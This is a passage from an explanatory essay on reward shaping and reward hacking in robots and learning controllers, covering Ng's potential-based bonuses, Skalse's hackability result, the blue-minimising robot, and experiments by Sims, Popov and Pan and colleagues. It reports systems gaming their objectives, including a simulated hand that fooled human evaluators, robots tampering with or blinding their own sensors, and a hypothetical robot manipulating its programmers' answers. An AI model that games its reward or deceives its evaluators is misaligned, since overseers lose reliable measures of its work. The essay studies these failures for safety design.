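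The guarantee holds for any potential, but some help the robot learn faster than others. The ideal potential for each state is its value, the total reward the robot could still collect from there by following the best policy. A designer who knew all these values would have little need for a learning program, so in practice the potential is a guess. In Klassen's example, a robot moves on a grid, and its moves go as intended about 80 percent of the time. Dividing the number of steps to the goal by 0.8 gives a reasonable estimate of how many moves the trip will take, and the potential is the negative of that estimate.

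Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows why a bad guess at the potential does no lasting harm. Many learning programs estimate how good each action is and revise those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that adding bonuses based on a potential leads to the same revisions as building the potential into the starting estimates, which experience can then correct.

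It is less clear how much the hint helps a real machine. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared these potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only slightly but were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

Ng and colleagues' method is designed to preserve whichever policy was best under the designer's original objective, even if that objective was a poor one. If the toy robot's objective is to maximise its largest single reading, falling is the best policy, and adding a potential-based bonus for standing upright would not change that.

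### When stopping halfway pays better

A bonus that isn't potential-based can do a lot of damage even when it is small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an imaginary environment that has only three states:

- In the common state, the robot earns 0. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds only with a small probability, ε.
- The next state is the instrumental goal, a necessary step on the way. The robot loses 1 point for every moment it spends there, and it can either stay or continue.
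- The last state is the terminal goal, which the designer actually cares about. It earns a large reward, *M*, and then the robot goes back to the common state.

Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1/100. The robot spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in each of the other two, so a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points. That is about 0.97 points a step, the best any policy can do. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, losing 1 point a step forever.

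Suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot and gives it 5 points for each step it spends at the instrumental goal, compared with 100 for reaching the terminal goal. A full cycle now earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 a step. A robot that maximises this proxy reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal and never reach the terminal goal, which is the worst outcome by the designer's own standard.

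Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this environment. Let *r* be the true reward and *V* the value of each state. Their proxy mixes the two,

(1 − β)*r* + β*V*,

where β measures how far the designer has confused being useful with being good in itself. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed level, a large enough *M* and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy the worst one in truth.

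The same knowledge about which states are useful can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how the designer turns it into a reward. This difference in design explains the apparent conflict with the earlier result, since value is also the ideal potential for Ng and colleagues' bonuses. A potential-based bonus rewards a rise in value and subtracts that reward if the value falls again, so without discounting a robot that stays put receives no bonus. Marklund and colleagues' proxy rewards the robot for being in a valuable state, and does so again at every step it remains there.

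Marklund and colleagues suggest that an environment is risky when it has high-reward states that the robot can't visit often and useful but unrewarding states that it can visit without limit. They find both in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In an earlier experiment, a program that learned its reward function from human feedback came to treat climbing the ladder as rewarding, and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

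People's judgements can easily cause this confusion. Someone who compares two short clips of a robot may prefer the one that ends closer to the goal because of what they expect to happen next. A common method of learning rewards treats that preference as evidence that the clip was good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, and the program has unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant.

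The proof about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings. They expect the problem to be much more widespread, but their evidence comes from video games and hypothetical cases rather than working robots.

### Changing the reading instead of the room

The simulated bicycle did approach its goal, and the boat did hit its targets. But when the objective depends on a sensor reading, a robot may also be able to improve the reading without changing anything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and earns the reward by closing its eyes.

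Suppose the robot loses 1 point a second for every mess it can see. Ten messes are in view, and each takes a minute to clean. During the first minute the robot loses 600 points, during the second 540, and so on, for a total of 3,300 points before the office is clean. If it blocks its own vision at the start, it loses nothing. Faster cleaning would narrow the gap, but no cleaning policy can lose fewer than zero points.

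Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward would not help here. A cap can rule out strategies that depend on an extremely high score, but the robot with its eyes closed gets only the score it would get for a clean office.

Rewarding something else tends to open another loophole. If the robot earns points for each mess it cleans up, it may create messes to clean. If a designer notices that the robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot could pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a sign of cleaning only while the robot wasn't rewarded for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

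The problem arises because the task concerns the whole office, but the robot can see only part of it. In theory, there is always a reward function that depends only on the robot's actions and observations and is equivalent to the true objective. For the cleaning robot, this function would have to account for which messes the robot saw before it stopped looking, what it has done about them since, and how likely someone is to have spilled coffee in the meantime. Amodei and colleagues say that such a function is often too complicated to use.

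In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme case, an imaginary device called the delusion box that lets an agent alter its own inputs. According to Amodei and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning agents use the box to make it appear that they are receiving a high reward, and neglect the objective in the outside world that the reward was supposed to encourage. If the reward arrives as one of these inputs, an agent that can set it to its maximum at every step cannot get more reward by pursuing the objective.

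A household robot has no delusion box and may have no way to reach its own sensors, but it doesn't necessarily need either to earn its reward without doing its job. A vacuum rewarded for a clean-looking camera image, for example, could park facing a white wall.

More capable machines might be able to interfere with the reading directly. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, reaches a program through some physical part. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. They call this form of the problem particularly difficult to avoid, but add that in relatively simple systems such problems may not arise, or designers can correct them during development without much harm.

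### How rarely a proxy is safe

With so many ways to go wrong, a designer might look for a proxy that stays safe no matter how hard the controller optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. For any policy π, let *J*ₚ(π) be its expected total score on the proxy and *J*ₜ(π) its expected total score on the true objective. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

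*J*ₚ(π′) > *J*ₚ(π) but *J*ₜ(π′) < *J*ₜ(π).

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but worsens the true result. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its score can never worsen the true result.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1 point. If the reward function covers only the attic, the robot gets 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This makes the reward function a hackable proxy for what the owner wants. If it covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, at least when the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, because none of the eight possible choices scores higher than another on the proxy and lower with the owner.

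Small changes in what the owner wants can make an unhackable proxy hackable. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each of the three rooms, and the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. The proxy is unhackable. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, it becomes hackable. The robot would choose to clean the attic and the bedroom, for 2 points, over the kitchen alone, for 1, but the owner values the first option at 2.5 and the second at 3.

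Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values each room at 1 and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. A policy of always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's values. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic on a coin toss, scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's values. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though the owner prefers the second, so the proxy is hackable.

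Randomness lets the robot change how often it does each thing by any amount. For example, it can clean the attic slightly less often and the kitchen much more often, which lowers the proxy score and raises the true one. Some trade of this kind is always available unless the two scores weigh everything in the same proportions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true objective does, or if either score is constant across policies. A proxy with the same ranking is as hard to write as the true objective, and a constant score gives the robot no guidance.

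The proof assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that the robot can reach every state. It makes no assumption about how the controller searches. A proxy therefore counts as hackable if a single pair of policies ranks differently on the two scores, even if no real training run would move between those policies. The result still holds when the comparison is limited to policies that do well on the proxy.

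One objection is that real robots optimise weakly and choose among few behaviours. Skalse and colleagues partly accept this. They call their definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

If the toy robot can only wave, walk or fall, its designer can test all three movements and see that scoring by the largest reading favours falling. A safe proxy exists for those three movements. The designer may not have picked it, but that is easy to check with such a short list. Checking soon becomes impractical as the list grows. With 10 movements, there are a million possible sequences of six.

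Weak optimisation protects the toy only until it discovers falling. A toy that never fell during development would walk under either objective, so its designer would see nothing wrong. It might then trip over a rug in someone's home and record a difference of 7 g for the first time. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and true scores rose together at first, but then the true score suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies caused this kind of failure in five of nine settings, so hackable proxies do not always cause it.

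*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, objects that Skalse and colleagues' standard is "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and say how bad the true result must be to count as a failure. It therefore compares the robot with a reference policy, such as the one the robot followed before. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

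Suppose the house-cleaning robot replaces an older one that cleaned each of the three rooms on one day in four, chosen independently. The owner values each cleaned room at 1 point, so the old robot earned an average of 0.75 points a day. A new robot whose reward covers only the attic might clean only the attic, which earns 1 point a day. The owner is then better off, even though the new robot neglects the other two rooms. But if the old robot cleaned each room on one day in two, it earned an average of 1.5 points a day, and the owner is worse off with the new one.

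This seems closer to what an owner cares about than a guarantee covering every policy. But to apply it, the designer has to measure the true result for both robots, and designers often use a proxy to avoid that measurement.

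## Whether a sensor-driven robot has a goal

A robot that follows a fixed rule and a robot that learned to raise a score can behave identically but need different corrections. A vacuum that backs away from a black rug may seem to dislike the rug, and a toy that keeps falling over may seem to enjoy falling. Explaining the behaviour by these apparent wants can suggest the wrong repair.

### The blue-minimising robot

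Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera across the scene and measures the colours in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue area and moves on. Someone watching might think its purpose is to destroy blue things, perhaps cancer cells that a surgeon has marked with blue dye.

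Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which casts a hologram of a blue object. Each time it enters, the robot fires through the hologram but not at the projector. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector.

Next, someone fits a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot starts shooting yellow things. It doesn't resist the person fitting the lens, try to remove the lens, or switch to targets that now look yellow, because its program contains nothing about lenses.

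Both cases are misfires. One commenter noticed that the robot would misfire even without such tricks, because white light contains blue. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, pure blue has red, green and blue values of 0, 0 and 255, while white has 255 for all three. A robot that checks only whether the blue value is above 200 will fire at a white wall.

Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximiser chooses actions for the results it expects, whereas this robot just carries out its program. One could still invent a goal that fits the robot's behaviour, such as minimising whatever the current camera setup represents as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding bends until the curve passes through every known point, and usually makes it worse at predicting new ones. He thinks the people who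 commissioned the robot had a goal, which was lost when they turned it into code.

He also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a separate module that can watch its actions but not control them. Even if the module learned exactly how a projector works, the robot would keep shooting the hologram.

### Thermostats and useful descriptions

A commenter named Richard objected that having a simple program doesn't rule out having a goal, any more than being made of atoms does. He defines a goal as any quantity that a control system keeps near a target. For the blue robot, the quantity is the number of blue objects and the target is zero, and firing the laser usually lowers the number. If the laser can't destroy some of the objects, the robot is still a control system, but one subject to a disturbance it can't overcome.

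Richard used a thermostat as a comparison. On a workbench, a thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature, but in a heated room it keeps the temperature near its sensor steady. If someone puts a candle beside it, the rest of the room gets colder, which makes sense only to a person who knows what the thermostat is regulating.

Alexander replied that a goal should persist when circumstances change. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because reprogramming would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot would let anyone change its lens or program. He added that if its goal were only to see less blue, it would shoot its own camera once and then stay still. He accepted that the robot had a goal in Richard's sense, but not one that was reflective or independent of context.

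Alexander's standard seems too strict for diagnosing a robot's behaviour. The Roomba that reportedly learned to drive backwards would probably not have resisted reprogramming either. But it drove backwards because doing so raised its score, and a designer who wanted to stop it would need to know that.

Another commenter defended "blue-minimiser" as a good scientific model because it is short and predicts most of what the robot does. The commenter argued that an engineer who wants blue cells destroyed will build the best device they can afford, so it will tend to look like a rather stupid creature pursuing the engineer's goal. This defence is fair for everyday use, but the description fails in unusual situations such as the hologram room, which designers most need to predict.

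### A robot that plans with a wrong picture of the world

In the same discussion, Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves just like Alexander's but, unlike it, chooses its actions for their expected results. The robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. Its objective penalises blue cells. In the hologram room, it fires because it predicts that the blue will disappear. When the blue stays, it fires again on its next visit because it never revises that prediction.

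Wei Dai asked what this robot wants, given that the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells. One commenter answered that it wants the fewest blue cells in its own model, which may not be a consistent preference about the real world. Another pointed out that unless the objective requires the grid to match reality, altering the camera would satisfy it as well as firing the laser would. The imaginary cleaning robot meets its objective in the same way when it closes its eyes.

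Planning therefore doesn't prevent the hologram mistake, and an observer who watched the robot fire could not tell whether a rule or a plan was responsible. But the two robots need different repairs. If an engineer corrects the planner so that it predicts that shots will pass through holograms and destroy projectors, it will aim at the projector without any change to its objective. Adding the same knowledge to Alexander's robot would not change its behaviour, even with the intelligent module, because its program never uses that knowledge.

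### When the robot's concepts stop fitting

The blue robot might also have learned its behaviour. In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) supposes that it was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for blasting blue objects. It would then look like a utility-maximiser after all, though a badly designed one.

The "splintering" in Armstrong's title happens when a concept was good enough in training, but the features it combines no longer occur together in new situations. Suppose the robot is surgical, and the blue cells it met in training were cancer cells marked with dye. Later it encounters healthy cells that are blue, cancer cells that are not, and loose dye in the body. Destroying blue things and destroying cancer cells are now different tasks, and the original reward doesn't determine which one the robot should do.

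Armstrong suggests designing the robot to notice this. It would treat its reward as a noisy approximation of some other goal, act cautiously across the plausible candidates, and ask its programmers which one they meant. It would repeat these steps as it learned more. In the later stages of his seven-stage scheme, the robot can predict and manipulate the programmers' answers, so they stop being informative and the robot has to remain somewhat cautious permanently.

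Armstrong says that none of this would happen naturally in a reinforcement learning agent, only that it might be possible to build. A later review note on the post describes it as closer to an "idea of a potential approach" than a finished theory. Even the first stage requires the robot to detect something besides blue, such as the size of a cell or how it changes. A robot that detects only blue can't detect that blue and cancer no longer coincide, just as a vacuum with only a cliff sensor can't distinguish a black rug from a staircase.

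### Comparing explanations of behaviour

The commenter who defended "blue-minimiser" judged the description by how briefly it predicted the robot's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned a similar idea into a calculation. It drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system through its physical workings and explaining it through beliefs and desires. The paper defines a *device* as a system described by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as a system described by the function it optimises. The same system can be described either way, so the calculation compares the two descriptions.

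Let *D* be the probability that the device explanations, averaged together, gave to the observed actions, and let *A* be the same for the agent explanations. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent explanations for a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device explanation lists a response to each of the 24 combinations of what is in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and which way it last moved (four). In an agent explanation, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes a best route. Both kinds allow for occasional errors.

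When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent explanations and 13 in a billion under the device explanations. Both figures are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but the first is about 940 times the second, which makes the probability that the triangle is an agent 99.9 percent. It was classified as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough. Running in circles and following the walls were both classified as the behaviour of a device. A rule for turning when a wall is in front explained the wall-follower's path better than a desire to avoid walls, which an observer might have seen in it.

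This method needs no access to the program, but it does need a full record of inputs and actions, enough knowledge of the surroundings to work out the best routes, and a list of possible goals. Orseau and colleagues' list contained only the four balloons. A triangle heading for a charging point could have looked like a device because the list didn't include charging. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge and biases, and call the resulting probability subjective.

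The method also can't distinguish between two explanations that are equally short and make the same predictions. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on this "knife edge", since "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The toy robot has the same problem because "fall whenever upright" and "get the largest reading" both predict that it will fall. A record of a thousand falls would not favour either explanation.

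### Testing whether the system would have adapted

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might count a rock as an agent if it was exactly the right size to block a pipe, even though the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They add that comparing description lengths is little use for a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice, because any description of that choice is short.

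Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time. The two chances swap. A mouse that knows about the change will go left, which makes it an agent in this sense.

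The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after by making the cheese no longer depend on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat and conclude that it is not an agent, because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, a policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

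The two approaches can therefore disagree. Orseau and colleagues say it is strongly tempting to describe the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo as wanting to win, even though it reacts to each position without searching ahead, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers. Kenton and colleagues' definition would generally exclude the same network once its training had ended. Wei Dai's robot is also hard to classify, because it plans but would apparently fail the adaptation test. Its fixed prediction prevents it from adapting when the laser stops working on blue things.

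To run an adaptation test, the experimenter has to change what the system's actions do so that a different policy becomes best, give the system a way to detect the change, and measure its policy after it has had time to adjust. Even then, the method can produce false positives unless further assumptions hold, including that every agent picks the best available policy in every situation, which real learning robots often fail to do.

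### Padding the floor

This thought experiment applies the adaptation test to the toy robot. On a hard floor, a fall changes its sensor reading from rest by up to 7 g, compared with 0.5 g for walking. Suppose the robot topples gently instead of dropping freely, so that the impact causes nearly all of the change. Its owner then covers the floor with foam so deep and soft that a fall changes the reading by only 0.4 g.

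A thin mat would be useless for this test. It might reduce the impact from 7 g to 3 g, but falling would still give a stronger reading than walking, so nothing would lead any version of the toy to change its behaviour. If the toy dropped freely, even the deep foam would not be enough, because the drop alone registers 1 g.

Three versions of the toy could look the same on the hard floor:

- A designer gave the first toy a fixed rule: when it has been upright for five seconds, it throws its weight forward. It does the same on the foam, because the rule takes no account of how hard it lands.
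- The second toy has a finished policy. A training program found that falling gave the strongest reading, and the manufacturer then switched learning off. This toy also keeps falling, although training on foam would have produced a different policy.
- The third toy is still learning. It falls at first, finds that falling now gives a weaker reading than walking, and eventually walks.

How soon the third toy changes depends on how it learns. Suppose it keeps an estimate of the reading each movement gives, and moves that estimate halfway towards each new result. Its estimate for falling starts at 7. After one fall on the foam it is 3.7, after two it is 2.05, and after six it is still slightly above 0.5. The seventh fall brings it down to about 0.45, and the toy starts to walk. If each result moved the estimate only a tenth of the way, the change would take 40 falls. An observer who stopped watching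 after five falls would wrongly conclude that the toy was following a fixed rule.

A toy that repeats whichever movement has given the strongest reading so far would keep falling on the foam, because the weaker readings there would never replace the 7 g it recorded on the hard floor. It learned to fall because of the readings, but it can't learn to stop unless someone clears its memory.

A change in behaviour can also mislead the observer. The foam might prop up a toy that is trying to fall, so the observer should check what the motors are doing as well as whether the toy is standing. A policy that has finished training might already have learned to fall on hard floors and walk on soft ones. It would then switch as soon as it detected the foam, without learning anything new.

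If the third toy does adapt, a variation of the test can show what it was optimising. The tester disconnects the sensor and feeds the controller a constant number. Changing the floor still affects how the toy moves but no longer affects its score, so there is nothing for the toy to adapt to. The toy was therefore optimising the sensor reading, and movement mattered only because it could raise that reading.

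### Choosing the repair

Neither the first toy nor Alexander's robot has an objective to rewrite, but a designer can improve their rules. The toy's designer can change the condition that triggers the fall or the action that follows. Alexander's robot could get an extra condition, such as firing only when a distance sensor detects something solid in the blue area. That would stop it from shooting holograms, though it would still shoot yellow objects through the inverting lens.

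The third toy needs a better objective. A designer could add a rule that stops it from throwing its weight forward, but the largest reading would still earn the highest score, so the toy might learn to fall backwards or run into furniture. Padding the floor stops the falls only while the padding is there. Back on a hard floor, the toy could fall by accident, record a high reading and start falling repeatedly again.

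To fix the second toy, the manufacturer has to improve the objective, train the toy again and install the new policy. Changing the objective alone would not affect the toy's behaviour, because the finished policy no longer uses the score. An extra rule could prevent the worst falls in the meantime.

### How students explained a simple robot

People who watch a robot usually have to guess which of these designs it has. In *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up*, Motz, Goldstein and Smith (2012) describe a two-week project in an introductory psychology course with 25 students, 20 of whom agreed to take part in the analysis. The project began with a Lego robot called SAM moving among boxes and a patch of bright light. The students, who knew nothing about its program, called out what it was doing and described it as frustrated, confused, happy and afraid of the dark.

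SAM had three fixed rules, similar to those of Braitenberg's vehicles. By default, it drove forward for up to three seconds and then turned gently for up to eight. If a touch sensor hit something, it backed up and turned away. If its light sensor's reading passed a threshold, it drove forward at full speed and played a jingle until the light faded. No rule responded to darkness, so a student trying to remove SAM's supposed fear of the dark would have found no rule to delete.

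The students then built their own robots, all running the same program. Some seemed smart and others dumb, as if they had different programs, but the differences came from how the robots moved and where the students had put the sensors. In a contest to collect ping-pong balls, faster robots generally did better in an empty arena. Once the teachers added heavy boxes, some of them wrapped in reflective foil, slower, more manoeuvrable robots did better. An observer who credited each robot's success to its intelligence would have overlooked the effects of its body and surroundings.

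Motz and colleagues report that students became more sceptical of such explanations in later quizzes and exams. One student wrote after the first week that behaviour comes from mental processes, including thoughts and feelings, but noted after the second that robots with the same program had behaved differently. This is weak evidence that the project changed how students think, because Motz and colleagues report no comparison group and print excerpts from only three students, who had just been taught the answer their teachers were looking for. Students rated how much they had learned at 3.28 out of 5, below the average of 3.63 for the course's other projects.

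The evidence for the initial habit is stronger, although the demonstration encouraged the habit. SAM had a name and large eyes that served only to make it look more like a creature. Motz and colleagues also cite a 1944 experiment in which undergraduates attributed human intentions to moving geometric shapes.

Motz and colleagues say that students could predict the robots' behaviour accurately only if they stopped using words for wants and feelings. That is reasonable for SAM, whose whole program was three rules, but it would be bad advice for a robot that is still learning, because knowing what raises its score may be the best way to predict what it will do next.

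## Experiments with controllers that evolve or learn

Researchers who evolve or train a controller write its objective themselves, so they can compare it with the controller's resulting behaviour. Most of them work in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking.

### Falling instead of walking

The closest recorded parallel to the toy robot is a 1994 experiment in which Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. He evolved both their bodies, which were made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that drove their joints. In each round, his program typically tested 300 creatures, kept the best-scoring fifth and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the score was a creature's average speed over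 the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and moved by falling over, with some somersaulting to keep moving a little longer.

Taller bodies scored higher because they travelled further when they fell. If a rigid pole topples without sliding, its centre moves horizontally by half the pole's height. The centre of a 2-metre pole therefore moves 1 metre, which averages 0.1 metres a second over ten seconds, and the centre of a 10-metre pole averages 0.5. Each extra metre of height raises the score without any joint having to move, whereas walking scores little until several joints move in the right order.

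Sims solved the problem by first letting each creature collapse, with its muscles off and no friction, and starting the test only once its centre of mass had stopped sinking. Creatures that evolved under this rule crawled, hopped and pulled themselves along.

The parallel with the toy is incomplete, because the simulator measured the creatures' speed from outside, so the score didn't depend on any sensor reading. Evolution could also reshape the creatures' bodies to suit the fall, while a toy's body is fixed.

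Peter Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump, and closing one loophole in his scoring exposed another. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Evolution usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but the creatures that earned them had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet high into the air. Scoring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have prevented this, because the head was near the ground while the foot was up.

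### Rewards for parts of a task

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it on another. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the arm never learned the task, so they added 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for having it at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for a finished stack. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

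One version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned it by turning the brick over. Sometimes the arm gripped the brick in a position that made stacking impractical. In other runs it picked the brick up but never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The bicycle that circled near its starting point had a similar fault, because a bonus meant to help with one step got in the way of finishing.

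Popov and colleagues eventually trained arms that stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that the arm could learn without the extra rewards, from the reward for a finished stack alone, if each training attempt began at a random point along a run by an already trained controller. Sometimes starting with the brick already in the gripper was not enough. Their paper is about making learning faster, and they mention the failures in a single sentence, without saying how often they happened.

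A designer can also have people score the behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object, with a reward learned from human judgements of camera images. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which only looked like grasping. A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can produce nearly the same image. The evaluators had the same problem as a robot vacuum whose cliff sensor gives the same reading for stairs and dark carpet.

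In another well-known case, the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2014) reportedly walked on its elbows in simulation, keeping its feet off the ground almost all the time. This would count as gaming the measure if low foot contact had been a proxy for stepping lightly. But the case is better described as a surprise than as a failure, because the project was about robots that keep going after damage, and a robot with broken feet would benefit from knowing how to walk on its elbows.

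### Nine faulty proxies

None of these researchers set out to measure when gaming happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks, trained controllers on each proxy, and then scored the behaviour on the true objective. The tasks were:

- **Traffic.** The controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among others that drive roughly as people do. The true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration.
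- **COVID.** Each day, the controller tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas.
- **Riverraid.** The controller flies a plane over a river in an Atari video game.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes, the controller chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using the last four hours of noisy sensor readings.

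Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fault. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights. In an *ontological* fault, it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a *scope* fault, it measures only part of the area or period that matters, as when a city monitors speeds on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

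They then made the controllers more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true score fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | rewards speed instead of short commutes | ontological | yes, abruptly |
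| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes, abruptly |
| COVID | penalises harm to health too little | misweighting | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | ontological | yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | ontological | no |
| Glucose | minimises health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes, without a sudden drop |

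The true score fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size. Misweighting did harm in one of four cases and ontological faults did harm in three of four, but nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the types of fault.

With the speed proxy, the car's behaviour changed abruptly as network size increased. Small networks let a self-driving car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, and traffic on the highway didn't have to slow down.

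This can raise the proxy while harming commuters, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars each have to travel 1 kilometre. If the last car merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres a second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to (19 × 25) ÷ 20 = 23.75 metres a second. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes, the average commute rises from 50 seconds to at least (19 × 40 + 600) ÷ 20 = 68 seconds, and longer waits raise it further. A designer who had tried only small networks would have seen the cars merge and had no reason to expect anything else.

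Longer training and better sensor information could also lower the true score. In Riverraid, giving smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true score rose and then fell. In the COVID task, more testing gave the controller better information about infections, yet the true score fell slightly while the proxy score stayed about the same. Better sensors therefore don't necessarily make up for a wrong objective.

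Whether some of the five results count as failures depends on which objective one accepts as the true one. In the glucose task, larger networks gave the patient more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true objective to be the cost to a patient with little money. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits, though many doctors would still prefer the treatment these networks gave.

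The proxy and the true score were positively correlated in nearly all the tasks, even where training on the proxy did harm, so checking for a correlation would not have caught most of these failures. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared a new policy with a trusted one. Each detector performed near or below chance on at least one task.

This study looked for a drop in the true score. Four years later, in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a robot can learn to game its objective while its true success rate rises, so a designer watching that rate would see only improvement.

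### Physical robots that scored themselves

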